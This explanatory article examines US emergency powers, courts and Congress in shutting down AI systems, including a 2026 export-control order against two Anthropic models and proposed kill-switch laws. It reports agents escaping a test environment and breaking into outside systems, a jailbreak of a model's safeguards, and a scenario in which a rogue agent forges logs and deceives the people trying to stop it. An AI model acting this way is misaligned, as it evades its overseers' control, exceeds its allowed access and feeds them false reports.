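# Emergency executive powers and legislative checks in shutting down a technology quickly

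## How emergency orders, legislatures and courts fit together

An emergency order is a binding government order that takes effect at once, before any hearing or public comment. Governments have used such orders to close banks, ground aircraft and block foreign payments, and in June 2026 an export-control letter from the US government led to the withdrawal of two AI models worldwide within hours. The executive (a president, minister or agency) usually holds this power because a danger can spread in days, while a legislature usually needs weeks or years to pass a law. The legislature acts mostly beforehand, by writing the statutes that grant and limit emergency powers. Courts mostly become involved afterwards, when someone harmed by the order sues.

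The US Constitution's only emergency clause allows the suspension of habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) during rebellion or invasion. An American official who wants to stop a technology must therefore find a specific source of legal authority elsewhere.

### Where a fast power comes from

The least dramatic source of emergency power is the permanent authority Congress has given some agencies to issue urgent orders in their own field without a presidential declaration. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, can issue an emergency airworthiness directive, an immediately binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft. Agencies can use such powers quickly and courts are familiar with them, but they apply only within the agency's field.

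Other statutes are dormant until a president formally declares a national emergency. A Senate committee counted some 470 emergency provisions in 1973, most of them dormant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). The Brennan Center for Justice, a progressive law and policy organisation, now lists about 150 powers that a declaration can make available, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Diamond's *One Emergency After Another* (2026) gives a count of nearly 100 provisions for which the declaration is the only condition. The best known of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), under which a president can block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

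Presidents have also claimed inherent power, which comes with the office and needs no statute. Theodore Roosevelt thought a president could do anything the nation needed unless the Constitution or a law forbade it. His successor, William Howard Taft, answered that a president has only the powers he can trace to a specific grant. In practice, presidents have often gone further than either theory allows. The Congressional Research Service describes how Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army in 1861 while Congress was out of session, trusting it to approve later, which it did. In March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks by proclamation, on doubtful statutory authority, and Congress passed a proper statute three days later.

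### The steel seizure of 1952

Congress does not always respond to a president's emergency order. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) arose from a labour dispute during the Korean War. The steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over and run most of the country's steel mills, because he said a stoppage would endanger troops in the field. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later that it could reject the seizure, but Congress did nothing.

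The companies sued. On April 30, 22 days after the seizure, a district court issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a government act while the case continues. An appeals court stayed (suspended) the injunction the same day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard argument on May 12 and 13, and ruled six to three against Truman on June 2, 55 days after the seizure. That is very quick for a case that reaches the Supreme Court, but a long time for an unlawful order to remain in force.

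Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion did not question the danger, but reasoned that Truman's order made new policy, which is Congress's job "in both good and bad times". Congress had passed statutes that allowed seizures under certain conditions, and the government admitted that it had not met them. The government called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants to prevent strikes. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote for the three dissenters that the president had a duty to carry out the defence programmes that Congress had funded, and that those programmes needed steel.

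Later courts have leaned less on Black than on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to Congress:

1. A president who acts with Congress's authorisation, express or implied, has the most power, and challengers face a heavy burden.
2. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight". Events are likely to decide such a case more than legal theory does.
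3. A president who acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress is at the "lowest ebb" of power and can win only if Congress has no say over the matter at all.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had used none of them. A shutdown law with a slow procedure may therefore leave a president weaker in a crisis than no law would, since bypassing the procedure moves the order from the middle category, where Congress has been silent, to the last, where presidential power is weakest.

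Jackson also doubted that a general emergency power would be wise, even if courts could create one. He suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". His example was Weimar Germany, whose governments suspended constitutional rights more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler obtained a suspension that was never lifted.

### Declaring a national emergency

By the early 1970s the United States had four declared national emergencies in effect, the oldest from 1933, and each kept all the otherwise dormant emergency powers available. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Its text appears in the House of Representatives' rules manual, under *Statutory Legislative Procedures*.

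Under the Act, a president declares the emergency, sends the declaration to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Congress does not vote first, and the Act does not define an emergency. The president must also name the statutes that he or his officials will use, and only those become available. Stopping a technology also requires a separate order that one of those statutes permits.

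An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. Each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it. The original Act gave Congress an easier way to end an emergency, but the Supreme Court ruled it out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Renewal has become routine. The Congressional Research Service listed 37 emergencies in effect in late 2021, and the first one under IEEPA, from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, was still in effect in 2026.

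### What a new statute has to pass

If no existing power fits, Congress can write one. A bill then meets a series of veto points, stages at which a person or body can block it:

1. A House committee has to take up the bill and report it to the full chamber.
2. The House leadership, usually through the Rules Committee, has to give it time on the floor.
3. A majority of the House has to pass it.
4. A Senate committee has to report it, unless the leadership finds a way round.
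5. Sixty of the 100 senators normally have to agree to end debate.
6. A majority of the Senate has to pass it.
7. Both chambers have to agree on identical wording.
8. The president has to sign it or let it become law unsigned. After a veto, two thirds of each chamber have to vote to override.

A court can still block a law after it passes, and passing one can be slow even when hardly anyone opposes it. The National Emergencies Act took about two years. Senator Frank Church introduced it in August 1974, and the Senate passed it that October. It then died in the House, where the Judiciary Committee was busy with the impeachment of Richard Nixon and the nomination of a new vice president. The House passed a new version in September 1975 by 388 votes to 5. The Senate took almost another year, and President Gerald Ford signed the Act in September 1976.

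### How a court stops an order

Someone who wants to stop an emergency order quickly asks a federal district court for a preliminary injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime (harm that a later payment could not repair), that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. To protect marine mammals, lower courts had limited the Navy's use of sonar in training. The Navy won. The case note *Winter v. NRDC* (2009) explains that national security and the need to train the fleet outweighed even a near certainty of environmental harm. A government that shuts down a technology to prevent a catastrophe will make much the same argument.

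Courts can block an executive ban on a technology. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The president told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. Neither cited a statute. Hegseth then formally designated the company a "supply chain risk". Within a month, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted an injunction in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had probably violated due process by giving the company no notice or chance to respond. The broadcaster DW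 reported that the order took effect only after seven days so that the government could appeal.

The First Amendment argument depended heavily on what officials had said and written about the company's opinions. An order that rests on a documented hazard would give a judge much less basis for finding a First Amendment violation. The Pentagon had sent two letters under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The California court ruled for Anthropic again in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

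Lin also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies act. It lets a court set aside an agency's action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, skips a required procedure or is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the agency gave no reasonable explanation. The APA does not cover the president personally, and Congress can exempt a statute from it. Judges usually defer to the agency on the facts and look only at the record it compiled. Diamond, a critic of recent emergency declarations, wants judges to probe harder for pretexts. Courts often treat an emergency declaration itself as a political question they cannot decide, so plaintiffs generally do better challenging the order issued under it.

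Procedure matters most when an agency writes a general rule. The agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the important ones and wait 30 days before the rule takes effect. The good-cause exception lets it skip these steps if it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and explains why. Courts read the exception narrowly, though a real threat to life is the standard reason for using it. An order to a single company usually does not count as a rule, so it does not require public comment. The company's complaint is then that nobody heard its side, as Anthropic argued.

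Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect an agency or a president to have clear authority from Congress, rather than vague wording, for steps of vast economic or political significance. The government has argued that emergency statutes deserve a looser reading because they are meant for unforeseen events. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected that argument in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Only two colleagues joined him on the point; three others reached the same result by ordinary reading of the text. However, a majority had rejected a similar argument in 2023, in a case on cancelling $430 billion of student debt. The doctrine would probably hamper an order to halt every frontier model (the most capable of their time) more than an order to suspend one model for a week, which looks like everyday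 regulation.

Compensation leaves the order in force. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and an owner can sue for the money afterwards. In 1952 the government argued that the steel companies needed no injunction for this reason. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument because it doubted that owners could recover money for a seizure that officials had no authority to make, and it thought the losses would be hard to measure. Owners have an even weaker claim when an order only forbids them to use their property in a certain way, as most shutdown orders would.

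### Three kinds of deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that customers or the public already use. How much an order can achieve depends on who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer chooses, and people use it over the internet without having a copy. A single order to the developer can therefore end access everywhere within hours. The developer is also an obvious plaintiff, because it can show a judge that the order cost it revenue.

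The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, and anyone may have downloaded them. An order can stop the developer from publishing more, and can apply to download sites and cloud providers within the country's jurisdiction. It cannot retrieve copies on private machines or abroad. A ban on publishing is also more open to a First Amendment challenge than an order to switch off a server.

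The third kind is a model built into another firm's product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described clients who connect Claude to their own products and supply some of those products to the government. If such a product relies on a hosted model, an order against the developer breaks the product too, and its customers may not know which model they were using. If the product contains its own copy of open weights, the order has to reach each manufacturer, perhaps through the regulator that already oversees the product. Removing a model from such systems takes time, even when the customer is the government. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude through Palantir, a software contractor, since November 2024. The president told agencies to stop using it "immediately" but gave the Pentagon six months.

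## Four positions on who should be able to stop an AI system

Two events in 2026 made this a practical question. In June, the export-control letter made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Over the summer, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Some people think the government already has the powers it needs for such cases. Others want a new statute. A third group fears the emergency power more than the technology. A fourth, smaller group thinks the legal debate neglects the harder problem of carrying out an order in time.

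### Using the powers that already exist

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly defended the June order, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out his account. Sacks said a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) on Fable 5, one of the two models. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He argued that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and he presented export controls as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models shared.

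The case for acting under existing law does not depend on who was right about the jailbreak. A company that earns money from a model has a reason to play down its dangers, and if the company refuses a request to stop, only a binding order will make it. Export law already lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. Congress might write a better law, but the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

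Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also welcomed the order, but his comments weakened the safety case for it. He wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out "forever", a decision that came from a quarrel over military uses of Claude. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

A much broader claim for presidential power dates from spring 2023, just after a group of technologists published an open letter asking AI companies to pause. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* called the letter naive, because the profit motive makes it impossible for companies to stop by themselves. It pointed out that Albert Einstein took his warning about the atomic bomb to President Roosevelt instead of asking industry to regulate itself. The article cited an estimate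 of a 5 percent chance that AI would exterminate humanity, and observed that airlines would ground whole fleets if the risk of a crash came near that figure. It concluded that the president could reasonably declare a national emergency immediately, if only to work out when a pause should begin.

The first steps would be milder than a shutdown. The president would place non-voting, government-paid directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. These directors would have access to every internal document about AI development and would send the president regular risk assessments to pass on to Congress. The order would lapse after a year unless renewed.

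The New Republic treated this as an inherent presidential power that Congress could override, and cited the Defense Production Act as further support. It argued that the 1952 steel seizure was different because steel mills did not threaten the existence of the state, and because the AI companies would keep their property while the government only collected intelligence. It also argued that if the Supreme Court still disagreed, the president could ignore it in a true emergency, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Roger Taney over habeas corpus in 1861.

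The point about property is the better of the two distinctions. A greater danger might persuade a judge, but, as Truman found, it would not take the place of a statute authorizing the order. The readiness to defy a court is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, since people can tolerate a fast order partly because a judge can undo it later.

### Writing a statute for the purpose

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want Congress to decide in advance who can stop an AI system. Their AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on July 23, 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies,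 as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. The government would therefore have clear authority to act, and a company could not claim that it was unable to comply.

Supporters cite the summer's incidents as a reason to hurry. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article on Lieu's congressional website, reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape their test environment and operated unchecked on the internet for four days. A person who did the same would have committed a felony. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. The article treats these incidents as warnings. It also cites a statement by more than 1,100 AI company employees asking the federal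 government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

Shutdown systems are common in other dangerous industries. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) notes that refineries and chemical plants have them. Parag Amin, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), compared a compulsory kill switch to the fire extinguishers that businesses must keep.

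California may act before Congress does. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order calling for an expert panel on AI safety (Chen, 2026, *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*). The panel's recommendations, released on November 18, would let the state shut down AI agents in an emergency through several layers of intervention instead of a single switch, and would require independent auditors to test models. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the current 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. These deadlines matter as much as the shutdown power because officials cannot stop a system if they do not know it has gone wrong.

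Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attached more conditions. In an essay of June 10, 2026, two days before the export-control letter, he argued that officials should be able to "block or deter" the release of a frontier model if outside assessors judged it too dangerous. The assessors would test for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei wanted AI models to pass a technical inspection before release, as the Federal Aviation Administration requires of aircraft before they carry passengers. Under his proposal, a government agency could also withdraw a model already in use. He asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

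Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones, but Amodei was also asking for a power the government could use against Anthropic's products.

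Requiring an outside assessment makes an arbitrary order less likely, but the assessment takes time. The requirement therefore suits a decision about whether to release a new model better than a decision about a model that is already breaking into hospital computer systems. In such an emergency, a statute would have to allow the order to come before the assessment.

Three days after the June order, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote that its legal authority was plausible but objected to a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". He argued that if Washington intends to switch frontier models on and off as national-security assets, Congress has to provide meaningful standards and a defined process. He left open whether the country should license frontier models at all. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*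 (Hendrix, 2026) likewise presented the order as evidence that companies need a more stable regulatory system.

A statute would help the government too, by putting its orders in the strongest of Justice Jackson's three categories.

### Limiting the power before anyone uses it

Many people who distrust emergency powers also take AI risk seriously. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier wrote about AI emergencies before most legislators did. In *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, Frazier (2024) examined how state governments could keep operating through one, and asked what powers legislatures might need and for how long. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warned that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for federal and state officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency had occurred. He published that essay on October 16 with the Cato Institute, a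 libertarian think tank.

Four days later, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complained that lawmakers wanted kill switches while leaving it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. An order might cover one model, all of a company's models, or a data centre that also hosts a hospital's records. A law that allows a shutdown to stop an imminent mass-casualty attack gives officials little discretion, but one that allows it for "national security" could cover almost anything. Klaassen and Frazier also cited a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. An official could therefore expect public support for a drastic order even on weak evidence.

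Juan Londoño of Cato was more concerned about retaliation. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), he argued that policymakers had moved quickly to restrain AI companies while the government's power to punish them had few clear limits, which put protected speech at risk. The injunction Anthropic won against the Pentagon in March is a reason to take this concern seriously, and the June order affected the same company less than three months later.

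These arguments support limiting the statute to a short, specific list of dangers and requiring a judge's approval before an order takes effect. Approval could come quickly, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, and the order can initially last up to 14 days. The government would at least have to show its evidence to someone outside the executive. How much protection this gives is uncertain, because a judge who hears about a technical threat at night, and only from the government, will be reluctant to refuse.

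The Cato Institute has long favoured a check by Congress instead of judges. Under its proposal, new emergency declarations would expire after about 20 days, or 90 days for those under IEEPA, unless Congress approved them. Gene Healy, a senior vice president at Cato, told Congress that a president can use most of the powers available in a declared emergency with little more than a signature (Healy, in *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers*). The reform probably would not have affected the June order, because the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is permanent and needs no emergency declaration.

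Some critics object to a kill switch no matter who controls it. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, compared the Lieu and Moran bill to a 1990s plan for an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. O'Grady regards a compulsory kill switch as a back door that would endanger critical infrastructure. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) went further, as its title suggests. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, expected serious harm to competition as well as security. Requiring a judge's approval would not answer these objections, because an attacker who took over the switch would ignore the requirement.

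### Whether anyone could carry out the order

President Trump has sounded relaxed about rogue machines, saying that "we always have something to stop them", with a little gear for the purpose. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) contrasted this remark with the fact that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so they have no single off switch.

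Jeff Colgan, a political scientist at Brown University, and three co-authors made the most developed version of this argument on October 28, 2026, in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). They contend that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system fast enough. They also think current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision.

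Colgan and colleagues are mainly interested in medium-scale dangers. In a threat to civilisation, officials might simply ignore legal obstacles. When someone misuses an AI system or it breaks down in an ordinary way, the government can order its owner to act. Their example of the difficult case in between is a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented data-centre capacity. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials for itself. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original model's developer has no control over the adapted version, so an order to that company would achieve nothing.

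Officials and companies would try more precise measures before cutting the power. They could revoke the agent's accounts, shut down the model, or ask the data centre's operator to turn off the machines. Each of these requires people to notice the problem, agree on it and act. A capable system could deceive, persuade or coerce those people, and could tamper with the computers that would carry out the order. The safeguards are therefore more likely to fail together than they would be by chance, because a hostile system would try to make them all fail.

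In some cases no shutdown order would help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. The latter have to be addressed beforehand, by reducing what an AI system can attack.

The need for speed could also take the decision away from officials. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If software has to stop a system within seconds, the law can set the rules for that software, but no president or judge will make the decision at the time.

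Legal authority still matters. The June order worked within hours because Anthropic controlled the servers and complied. Colgan and colleagues think that when a company refuses, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, which can order the operator to act but take time.

### Where the positions part

How urgently Congress needs to act depends first on whether existing statutes cover AI systems. The June order, as Anthropic described it, treated any foreign use of a hosted model as subject to export controls. Rozenshtein doubts that the controls reach that far, because they have not traditionally applied when foreign customers use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already clearly cover it.

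Supporters of these positions also expect different things from judges. Officials who rely on old statutes need courts to keep deferring to presidents, a practice that Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes as long-standing. People who fear emergency powers want courts to defer less. Supporters of a new statute depend less on deference, since clear authorisation would make an order easier to defend before a sceptical judge. The first ruling may matter more than the final one if a shutdown is meant to last only a few days.

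Another disagreement is over how easily Congress could check the president. The New Republic reassured its readers that Congress could override him, but in practice that would require overcoming a veto. Attempts to stop President Trump from using emergency powers for a border wall and for tariffs both failed. A new shutdown statute could also face a veto. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that AI legislation will have to survive one from an administration that prefers light regulation. Cato's proposal would reverse the default, so that an emergency would end if Congress did nothing.

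Lieu and Moran's bill partly addresses the doubt about whether a shutdown order would work, because it would require companies to build the means of shutdown in advance. That helps only while the developer still controls the system.

The deepest disagreement is over whether a late shutdown or a wrongful one does more harm. If a late shutdown would do 99 times as much damage as a wrongful one, an order would be worth giving whenever the chance of disaster was above 1 percent. The comparison with grounded airliners rests on roughly this reasoning, which is persuasive if the estimates are sound. But nobody can measure a 1 percent chance of an event without precedent, so an official who wanted to shut down a disfavoured company could nearly always claim one. The calculation also leaves out the harm to hospitals and businesses that have come to depend on a model, and the precedent that each order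 sets for the next. A short time limit on orders would make a wrongful one much less harmful without delaying a justified one, although officials would have to show within days that the danger was real.

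## Export controls: the June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country. The US government had applied them to AI mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them against two AI models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. By about 10 p.m. that day, no customer anywhere could use either model.

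Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that used it to find and repair weaknesses in software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked any request that looked like a step towards a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that a user who got past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

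Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted emergency export controls before Fable came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

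### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it, and then the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy raised it on a call about something else. Cai and Haslett were told that Amazon was answering a request for feedback (*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

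Friday went as follows, in Eastern Time:

- In the morning, Bessent, the White House chief of staff and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, met to discuss the model.
- Around noon, officials asked to speak to Dario Amodei, who was on the phone within an hour and a quarter, according to a person close to Anthropic.
- At 1 p.m., by the company's account, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei spoke to officials three times that day and argued that the jailbreak was a narrow one.
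- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.
- By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The export regulations define a foreign person as any organisation incorporated abroad or any individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a customer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

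Those terms did not restrict American users in the United States. But the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone to be sure of complying. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. The shutdown suited some officials too. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models.

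Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. The list included more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

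The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and to report serious jailbreaks promptly.

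### What the two sides said

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks and from officials who spoke anonymously to Axios and to Cai and Haslett. Anthropic's account comes from its posts, beginning with *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and from people close to the company.

| Point in dispute | The government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the jailbreak exposed | Dangerous cyber abilities. Officials took Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had "proof". | A few minor software flaws that people already knew about. In one case Fable also wrote code to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. |
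| Notice before the letter | Officials spent hours on Friday asking the company to pull the model. | The demand came at 1 p.m., with 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat. |
| The company's response | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company did not take the matter seriously. | Amodei tried to clear up a misunderstanding about a narrow jailbreak. |
| The release on June 9 | The company's assurances about its safeguards soon looked doubtful. | The government knew the release date, helped test the safeguards and did not object. |

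The public evidence about the jailbreak favours Anthropic, although much of it comes from the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), itself part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and thought them extremely strong.

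The government has not published evidence of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked who did the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

Officials had a reasonable worry, although Amazon's report was weak support for it. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept Fable's users from the same abilities. A small jailbreak did not show that a much worse one was possible, but nobody could rule it out that Friday afternoon. That uncertainty could justify a pause of a few days while experts checked, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Fable offline until the end of the month.

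### The statute and the letter

The order rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control dual-use items, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

BIS usually imposes licence requirements by publishing a rule. To act faster, it can send an is-informed letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. HSF Kramer, a law firm, notes that Nvidia received some in 2025. The June letter used the same procedure but covered every foreign person in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls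 that breadth unprecedented.

The procedure is fast because few people have to agree. Kessler testified that the letter was not reviewed by other agencies and did not need to be. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. Stopping Anthropic from supplying the models therefore took fewer approvals than granting it a licence would have.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding some factual basis, but the law firm found no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person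 regardless of country or purpose. The government could reply that a narrower order would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company anywhere. That is a good reason to make Anthropic check its customers, but it does not explain why the order had to cover a British government institute.

The second provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817, concerns emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls and expressly mentions informing a company that it needs a licence as one way to impose them, which helps the government. But the controls are meant for technologies that the government has already identified through a process involving several agencies and public notice. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce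 had completed that process for Anthropic's models and, if not, what allowed it to skip the step. They also asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

It is also unclear whether these provisions cover AI models. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify that other item. Commerce had also never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 controlled some model weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it.

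### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Even if the models are controlled technology, a licence requirement applies only when somebody exports them. A user in Toronto sent Fable a question over the internet and received an answer. The model stayed on its servers, and the user never saw its weights or code.

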